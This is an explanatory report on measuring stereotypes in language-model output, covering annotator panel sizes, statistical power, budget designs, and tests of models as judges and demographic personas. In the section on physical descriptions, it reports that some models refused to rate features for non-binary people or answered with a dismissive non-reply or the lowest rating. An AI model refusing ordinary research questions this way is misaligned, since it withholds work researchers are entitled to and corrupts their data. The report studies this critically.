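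Twelve annotators is a sensible size for a pilot because it is enough to show whether annotators differ widely, but it shouldn't be cited as the number at which an evaluation becomes reliable.

### Estimating how many people see a stereotype

A team that wants to know what share of people would see a stereotype in a particular output is running a small opinion poll. With three annotators, the estimate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If annotators are chosen randomly and split evenly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way with 12 annotators, 15 with 40 and 10 with 100.

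*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) shows that small panels can conceal disagreement about real model output. Forty annotators from India and the United States judged the chatbot's last reply in each of 990 conversations, answering 24 questions about safety, including some about unfair bias. For about a quarter of the conversations, the annotators were almost evenly split between "safe" and "unsafe", with 15 to 25 votes for each.

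If 25 people called a conversation safe and 15 called it unsafe, three annotators drawn at random from those 40 would all agree 28% of the time, making a disputed conversation look like a clear case. The majority of the three would contradict the majority of the 40 about 31% of the time. With five annotators, that would fall only to 26%.

Even 40 annotators don't give a fixed answer. Aroyo and colleagues repeated the exercise four months later with 19 of the same people. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Using more annotators helps average out such changes.

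Some groups also need more annotators than others. In this study, women's answers were closer to one another than men's (an average distance of 0.037 compared with 0.060). A group's average is less certain when its members disagree more, so the study would have needed more men than women to estimate both groups' averages equally precisely.

For outputs that divide people into opposing camps, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about 20 annotators per item are enough to estimate the division and attribute it to groups. Adding more improved precision only slightly. Some variation remained however many annotators there were, and the researchers suspect it is noise in the data.

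Other studies also find diminishing returns, but at different points. Wen and colleagues tested how well existing votes predict another annotator's label for the emotion in a line of dialogue. Across three collections, the second vote reduced prediction error only 32% to 38% as much as the first. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) starts with 100 annotators per item and measures how much of the benefit remains with 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50. As its title suggests, how many annotators are enough depends on the metric.

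Because returns diminish with each added annotator, a team can save money on obvious cases by starting with three annotators and adding more only where they disagree. This approach misses every stereotype that all three overlook, which is 34% of them if each annotator independently has a 30% chance of noticing one. A team that works in stages should also send a random sample of unflagged outputs to a larger panel to estimate how many stereotypes the small panels miss.

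### Comparing two models

Comparing models requires only enough information to tell them apart, not an accurate label for every output. Several recent studies examine whether a limited budget should go to more texts or to more annotators per text. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to judging a restaurant by having 1,000 people each try one meal or having 20 people each try the same 50 meals.

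Most of these studies are simulations. The researchers start from real labels and create two artificial models, one that answers exactly as people do and another whose answers include some noise. They then check how often a test with a given number of texts and annotators detects that the second model is worse. Both models label text, as a sexism detector does, rather than write it.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports that even five to ten annotators per text were often too few to compare models reliably. When the test used the average gap between the models' ratings and people's, 1,000 texts needed at least 25 annotators each, or 25,000 labels. When it counted how often each model came closer to people's ratings, adding texts helped more than adding annotators.

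*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and arrived at much smaller label counts. Its main result is that 1,000 labels or fewer can be enough, usually with more than ten annotators per text. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because this result is for quite a noisy second model, and a large difference between models takes far fewer labels to detect than a small one.

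One of their collections, DICES, consists of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. The best designs based on it were:

| How the models are compared | Smallest budget that worked | Annotators per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the most common label | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Gap between the shares of each label | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Number of conversations on which each model is closer | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

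The last column, calculated from the other two, shows a design with only six conversations, which is too few to judge a real chatbot. The design works in the simulation because the second model's answers are noisy in much the same way on every text, so a few texts are enough to reveal the pattern. A real model might stereotype nurses but not engineers, and a test on six outputs could easily miss that.

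The best number of annotators also depended on the statistic. For the gap between shares, 80 per conversation gave the clearest significance test, but seven gave the narrowest range of uncertainty. Pandita and colleagues say they haven't checked their results against new human data, which would have cost more than their laboratory could afford.

When a team scores each model only against the most common label, a larger panel can make the better model harder to identify. In one simulation with 2,500 labels in total, the better model scored higher in 86% of tests when one annotator labeled each of 2,500 comments, 70% when five annotators labeled each of 500 comments, and 23% when 250 annotators labeled each of ten comments. With only ten comments, many of the other tests were probably ties.

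#### The same people read many texts

Like the pooled analysis of the EXIST tweets, these simulations don't account for the fact that one strict annotator may affect hundreds of labels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked individual annotators and found that the earlier approach had been too optimistic. When they compared average gaps between models' and people's labels, the best number of annotators per conversation in DICES rose from 40 to 100. For a collection of toxic comments, the best number per comment rose from 9 to 20, and the label budget rose from 500 to 1,000.

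The figure of 100 was the highest number tested, so the optimum could be higher. It also comes from a design with 1,000 labels, which covers only ten conversations at 100 labels each. For comparisons with the most common label, one annotator per comment remained the best choice in the toxicity data, but the budget grew from 500 to 2,500.

Using separate groups of annotators is part of the problem. In the toxicity data, each group labelled its own batch of 20 comments, so a batch could look unusually toxic because its annotators were strict. The EXIST data have a similar structure, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that no annotator worked in more than one panel. If a team gave one model's outputs to one group and a second model's to another, it might mistake differences between the groups for differences between the models.

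#### Evidence for one annotator per output

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend few annotators per output, unlike the simulations that favour large panels. They studied systems that translate from English into German and Chinese. Professional translators had marked the errors in 181 documents, three to each document. The researchers repeatedly sampled smaller evaluations from these data and checked how often two such evaluations ranked the systems consistently.

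Riley and colleagues found that, for the same number of ratings, having one translator rate each document gave more stable rankings than having two translators rate half as many documents. The choice of documents apparently caused more variation than the choice of translator. The translators were experts with detailed guidelines, and Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks may differ. They cite earlier work in which scoring a single translation took at least 15 ratings from crowd workers. They studied only rankings, so their advice doesn't cover measuring how often a model produces stereotypes.

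The study's other main finding should apply more easily to stereotype detection. Rankings were much more stable when the same person rated every system's version of a document, roughly twice as stable for German. If one annotator reads both models' answers to the same prompt, a tendency to flag too much or too little affects both and largely cancels out when the models are compared.

A calculation for stereotypes also favours more outputs over more annotators per output. Suppose 10% of one model's outputs and 15% of another's contain a subtle stereotype, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With perfect labels, it would need about 680 outputs from each model. If a single annotator judges each output, catching 30% of stereotypes and wrongly flagging 5% of clean outputs, it would need about 7,500. The three-of-twelve rule would reduce this to 1,160 outputs but require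 nearly 14,000 judgements per model. Generating outputs costs almost nothing, so using one annotator per output is cheaper.

This works only if annotators are equally good at spotting both models' stereotypes. If one model writes crude stereotypes and the other writes flattering ones, annotators will catch more of the crude ones, and the second model will look better than it is, no matter how many outputs they annotate.

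### Three thousand judgements, divided two ways

A team that can pay for 3,000 judgements could have three annotators read each of 1,000 outputs, or twelve read each of 250. The comparison below again assumes that 10% of outputs contain a subtle stereotype, and that each annotator catches 30% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean outputs.

| | 1,000 outputs, 3 annotators each | 250 outputs, 12 annotators each |
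|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes caught by at least one person | 66 of 100 | 25 of 25 |
| Clean outputs flagged by at least one person | 128 of 900 | 103 of 225 |
| Result of a stricter rule | Majority: 22 caught, 7 false alarms | At least three flags: 19 caught, 4 false alarms |
| Chance of catching at least one case of a stereotype that occurs in 1 of 500 outputs | 73% | 39% |
| Margin of error for the share of people who see a stereotype in one output | Too coarse to be useful | About 28 points |

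The first design is better for a developer looking for examples to fix, because it finds more than twice as many stereotypes and is much more likely to find a rare kind. The second is better for studying individual outputs, such as stories that the team already knows people disagree about, though 12 annotators give only a rough idea of how opinions differ.

The table leaves out how many different people do the reading. The same three annotators could judge all 1,000 outputs, or 100 annotators could judge 30 each. Suppose annotators flag 30% of outputs on average, but individuals typically differ from that average by 15 points and outputs by 20. The margin of error for the overall rate is then:

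| | 1,000 outputs, 3 annotators each | 250 outputs, 12 annotators each |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible pool (3 or 12 people) | 17 points | 9 points |
| Pool of 100 people | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |

With the smallest pools, the second design looks better only because it uses 12 people instead of three. With 100 people, the first is slightly more precise. Training 100 people costs more than training three, but if the same three people read everything, most of the 17-point uncertainty comes from the choice of those three and would remain even if they read 10,000 outputs.

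## Can language models stand in for the annotators who are missing?

Recruiting and training a hundred annotators is expensive, and some groups, such as non-binary people, are hard to recruit. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with language models in two ways. They let a model judge the outputs in place of people, or they give a model a *persona*, an instruction to answer as, say, a Canadian woman over 46, in the hope that its answers will reflect the views of a group missing from the pool.

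Using a model as a judge requires evidence that its labels match the verdict of a good panel, while using a model persona requires evidence that its labels match those of the group it imitates, including where that group differs from everyone else.

### Models as judges

In 2023, Hada and colleagues had GPT-4 score the sentences in *Fifty Shades of Bias*, and its scores correlated at 0.81 with those of their 20 annotators. But when a sentence only implied its bias, GPT-4's explanations were often wrong. It may have matched the annotators' scores by relying on surface features, since the sentences that people scored highest mostly compared men and women openly.

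The GSI:detect competition tested newer models in 2026, though on Italian texts that people wrote. Each system had to predict the share of the four annotators who had said yes to a text. Comandini and colleagues scored the systems like this:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + average squared error ÷ variance of the human values)

A perfect system scores 1, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.50. The table also includes estimates, based on the annotators' votes, of how additional people would have scored if they were similar to the original four and answered yes or no. None of the models in the table saw any labelled examples.

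| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Four more people (estimate) | 0.79 |
| Two more people (estimate) | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano (organisers' baseline) | 0.61 |
| One more person (estimate) | 0.60 |
| Best panel of models | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 14B (organisers' baseline) | 0.54 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 |

GPT-5 did almost as well as two extra annotators. The scoring favours single models a little, because a model can limit its error by answering 0.5 when the text is unclear, while a person has to choose 0 or 1. So Llama's 0.63 doesn't mean that it judges the text better than a person does.

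The panel of models allows a fairer comparison because Greco and colleagues collected four yes/no answers per text and took the share of yes answers, just as the organisers did with people. Their best panel used Llama 3.3 70B twice, once with English instructions and once with Italian, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. It scored 0.57, slightly worse than one additional person would have. Four more people would have scored about 0.79.

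Labelled examples didn't reliably help. GPT-5 scored 0.68 with four examples in its instructions, slightly less than with none. *Festa at GSI:detect* (Festa, 2026) found that examples made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at naming the kind of stereotype but not at predicting how many people would see one.

Models also recognise some kinds of stereotype better than others. In *Team Prisma at GSI:detect* (Zaghi, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given 35 examples and correctly classified 88% of the stereotypes about physical appearance but only 46% of those about behaviour in relationships. The relationship stereotypes include the belief that women need protection, which people also tend to overlook.

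GPT-5's score would fall if it flagged a stereotype that all four annotators had overlooked, so the competition can't show whether models can detect stereotypes that people miss.

### A model judge checked against readers

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge text that language models wrote. Thirteen models wrote persuasive messages from 150 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the recipient was male or female. Ten of the models also wrote political arguments for male and female audiences. GPT-4o then compared the two texts in each pair on 19 features of persuasive language.

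Messages to women were more affectionate and polite than messages to men, which were more direct and focused on the task. For example, when asked to persuade a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 told a brother that it would be "a game-changer" for their careers and promised a sister quality time together.

Human readers then compared the message pairs written by Llama 3.3 70B. Judging all 19 features would have been too much work, so the researchers asked them simpler questions, such as which message sounded warmer and which more practical. The readers more often chose the messages to women as warmer and the messages to men as more practical, which confirmed the overall pattern. Their answers can't confirm each of the 19 features or GPT-4o's verdict on any particular pair.

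GPT-4o's individual verdicts were less stable than the overall pattern. Only 75% of its scores for messages and 81% of those for arguments stayed consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. They averaged the scores from both orders, which removes much of this inconsistency from a comparison of 150 pairs, but any single score remains doubtful. In the bedtime-story study, a GPT model also agreed poorly with three readers about individual pairs of stories. Model judges are therefore easier to trust for measuring an average difference between two sets of outputs than for deciding whether one story contains a stereotype.

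### Personas

Mohammadi and colleagues tested personas on 692 tweets from the EXIST sexism data. They gave the model a gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and told it that it had "the cultural and personal background of someone with these demographics". They used 56 combinations of traits found among the real annotators. Each model answered six times per tweet, and they used the majority answer.

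| Model | English, no persona | English, persona | Spanish, no persona | Spanish, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 47% | 43% | 43% |

The percentages are the shares of tweets that the model labelled correctly. Only GPT-4o in Spanish did better with personas, and a difference of two points could easily be chance with fewer than 400 tweets per language. The test shows that personas don't make a model more accurate overall. But because it compares the answers with a single label per tweet, it can't show whether a model told to answer as an older woman labels tweets the way older women do.

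*Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) tested this on 7,958 EXIST tweets. Each tweet had six annotators, a woman and a man from each of three age groups. The models answered six times per tweet with matching personas, and the study correlated their share of yes answers with the real annotators' share. It then repeated the test without personas. The table gives the best result from any type of persona.

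| Whose labels | Llama 3.1 8B, no persona | Llama 3.1 8B, best persona | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, no persona | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, best persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Women | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Men | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Aged 18–22 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Aged 23–45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Aged 46 or over | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

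Both models' labels matched women's labels slightly better than men's, and matched the labels of people aged 23–45 slightly better than those of the other age groups. But no persona improved the match with the group it was supposed to imitate. For example, the model with no persona predicted young people's labels better than the model told to be young.

The wording of the instruction mattered more than the persona. When the persona specified gender, age and country, Llama's correlation was 0.56 with the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona" and 0.36 with the instruction to interpret the tweet from that perspective. A team that tried only one wording could misjudge how well the model imitates a group.

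These results are weaker evidence against personas than they appear. Demographic traits explain very little of how the EXIST annotators labelled, so even a perfect imitation would hardly have changed the labels. A fairer test would use texts on which the groups are known to differ. Still, Llama matched the annotators less well with personas, so the personas changed its answers in ways that had little to do with how members of these groups actually label, as a caricature would.

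Asking a model to imagine a whole panel of annotators didn't help either. Greco and colleagues had each of eight models imagine four annotators, of whom one notices subtle stereotypes, two are moderately sensitive and one sees only explicit cases. All eight models predicted the GSI:detect scores less well this way than when asked directly for a score.

#### Four personas that flagged too little

Zaghi built more detailed personas for the same competition. They matched the real annotators' gender, approximate age and education, and had personality traits, values and a life story. With these personas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 17% to 29% of the texts, while the real annotators flagged about 54% on average. A persona designed to be sensitive, a 29-year-old woman with a PhD, flagged the fewest texts.

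The personas' scores suggest a technical fault rather than excessive strictness. On a measure of agreement with the human scores where 1 is perfect, the personas reached only 0.08 to 0.15. A strict reader who flagged 22% of the texts, choosing only from those that all four people had flagged, would reach about 0.4. The software counted any reply it couldn't read as "no stereotype", and Zaghi suspects that limits on the number of requests may have spoiled some replies from the persona that ran last. If many replies from all four personas were lost, their low flagging rates are weak evidence about how personas judge stereotypes. Counting failed replies separately would have shown whether this happened.

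### Difficult texts matter more than demographics

A model may match one group of annotators better than another for reasons unrelated to whose view it represents. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* compared several explanations and found that how much people disagreed about a text predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did. Models match people less well on texts that people disagree about more, regardless of the people's demographics.

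This could explain the small advantage for women in the EXIST results. If the women happened to agree with each other slightly more than the men did, their average would be less noisy and any model would match it better. Noisier averages probably also explain why the correlations are lower for age groups than for women or men, since two people from each age group labelled each tweet, compared with three of each gender.

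A model can have a high overall match with a group of annotators and still fail on every text where that group disagrees with the others. If the group differs from everyone else on 5% of outputs, the model can miss the group's view on all of them and still agree with it on most of the other 95%. Researchers need to report the match separately for the texts where the groups disagree.

### Why several models can miss the same stereotype

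Four models on a panel may well overlook the same things, because the companies that build them train them on much of the same web text and use similar methods to make them polite. The study of contentious topics found that several models tended to lean the same way on the same demographic traits within a dataset.

Greco and colleagues also tested a panel of four different models, which scored 0.56. Their published figures allow a rough estimate of how much these models' mistakes overlapped on the 200 texts that the researchers used to choose them:

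| Pairs compared | Texts with the same yes/no label |
|---|---|
| Two people | 79% |
| A model and a person | About 74% |
| Two models | Almost 80% |

If the models had labeled the texts as these people did, apart from unrelated mistakes, two models would have agreed on only about 70% of the texts. They agreed with each other more often than that, and more often than they agreed with people, so they must have shared many of their mistakes. Adding more such models therefore helps little, as with human annotators whose errors correlate. By the same calculation, four more people would predict the people's scores more accurately than any number of such models.

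Three of these four models belong to the Llama family, including one adapted for Italian, and the fourth is a Gemma 3 model. A panel with more varied origins might share fewer mistakes. Pauli and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 72B, from a different company, and the two judges ranked the 19 features similarly (correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments). This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on the choice of judge, but two judges that make the same mistakes would also agree. Only comparison with human readers could rule out shared mistakes, and the human readers answered only the simplified questions.

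#### Judging text from the same family

The risk of missing a stereotype is greatest when the judge is related to the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model writes "Sara made everyone feel welcome" because similar stories in its training data usually continue that way. A judge trained on similar data is likely to treat the sentence as ordinary for the same reason, and so fail to flag the stereotype.

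In several studies, a GPT model judged text written by other GPT models. GPT-4 scored sentences by GPT-3.5 in *Fifty Shades of Bias*, and GPT-4o labelled stories by GPT-4 in *SPAGBias*. In the persuasion study, GPT-4o judged GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini along with ten other models, but the people and the Qwen judge checked only the texts by Llama 3.3. GPT-4o did find large gender differences in GPT-5's messages, but it is unknown whether people would have found more.

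A team can test whether model judges overlook stereotypes in text from their own model family without much extra work. It would have judges from two or three companies score outputs from all of those companies' models, and have people read a sample from each model. If each judge finds fewer stereotypes than people do in its own family's text, but not in the others', the judges are undercounting because they are related to the models they score.

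### How people and models read physical descriptions

Developers sometimes have a model describe a person's appearance instead of guessing their gender, because they assume a phrase like "a chiseled jawline" is neutral. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people in the United States to rate from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each of 316 such features. Participants associated 53% of the features significantly more with one gender than with the others.

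Of 16 models given the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average correlation with people's ratings, at 0.67, and GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest, at 0.17. As a group, proprietary models did only slightly better than models anyone can download.

Models mostly gave ratings between 3 and 5, while people used the whole scale, so a model judge would understate how strongly readers connect a phrase with a gender. Models' ratings also matched people's less closely for men than for women, and inconsistent human ratings don't explain that gap. If the gap carries over to stories, model judges may be weakest on stereotypes about men, which some human annotators may also overlook.

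The third difference is that some models declined to answer, and they did so much more often when the question was about a non-binary person, the group most often missing from annotator pools. One typical reply, that non-binary people "can have any eye shape, just like anyone else", is true but doesn't answer a question about what people are likely to say. Gemini 3 Flash and models trained to follow instructions accounted for almost all of these refusals. Some models refused by giving the lowest rating, which a program that collects only numbers would record as a real opinion.

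Even a perfect match with the human ratings wouldn't have supplied the views of non-binary people. Those ratings show how Americans in general see non-binary people, which may differ from how non-binary people would read the same descriptions.

Training on human ratings made a small model much more useful. Wan and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on part of their data, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with the held-out ratings. Claude's 0.67 came from a test with a different set of features, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that data from the right people can matter more than model size.

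### What models can do now

Models are already good at reading large volumes of text. Pauli and colleagues paid between $1.15 and $1.30 for GPT-4o to compare 150 pairs of messages in both orders on all 19 features, or less than half a cent per comparison. A team could have a model score every output, then have people review the outputs it flags and those on which several models disagree. People would then spend their time on outputs that are more likely to contain a stereotype.

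If people read only the outputs a model flags, they won't find the stereotypes it misses. Suppose a model screens 10,000 outputs and flags 1,500. If people read a random 500 of the other 8,500 and find stereotypes in 25, the model has missed about 425 such outputs in total, probably between 260 and 590. Without that sample, the team couldn't estimate how many the model missed. Readers can miss stereotypes too, so they should include people who are likely to notice the ones the model misses.

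To show that a model can replace a missing group, researchers would first need labels from that group. They could, for example, recruit 30 non-binary annotators to label a few hundred model-written stories, including some on which they and other annotators disagree. On those disputed stories, a model given a non-binary persona should predict the group's labels better than the same model without the persona, and better than annotators from outside the group. It should also predict them almost as well as one member of the group predicts the other members' labels. The researchers would have to repeat the test for other kinds of text and for each new model.

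None of the persona studies meets this standard, but most used small or older models, so newer ones may do better. The test also requires recruiting the people the model is supposed to replace. If a model passed, it could extend the judgements of 30 people to thousands of outputs, and members of a small group would no longer have to read every story about their group.
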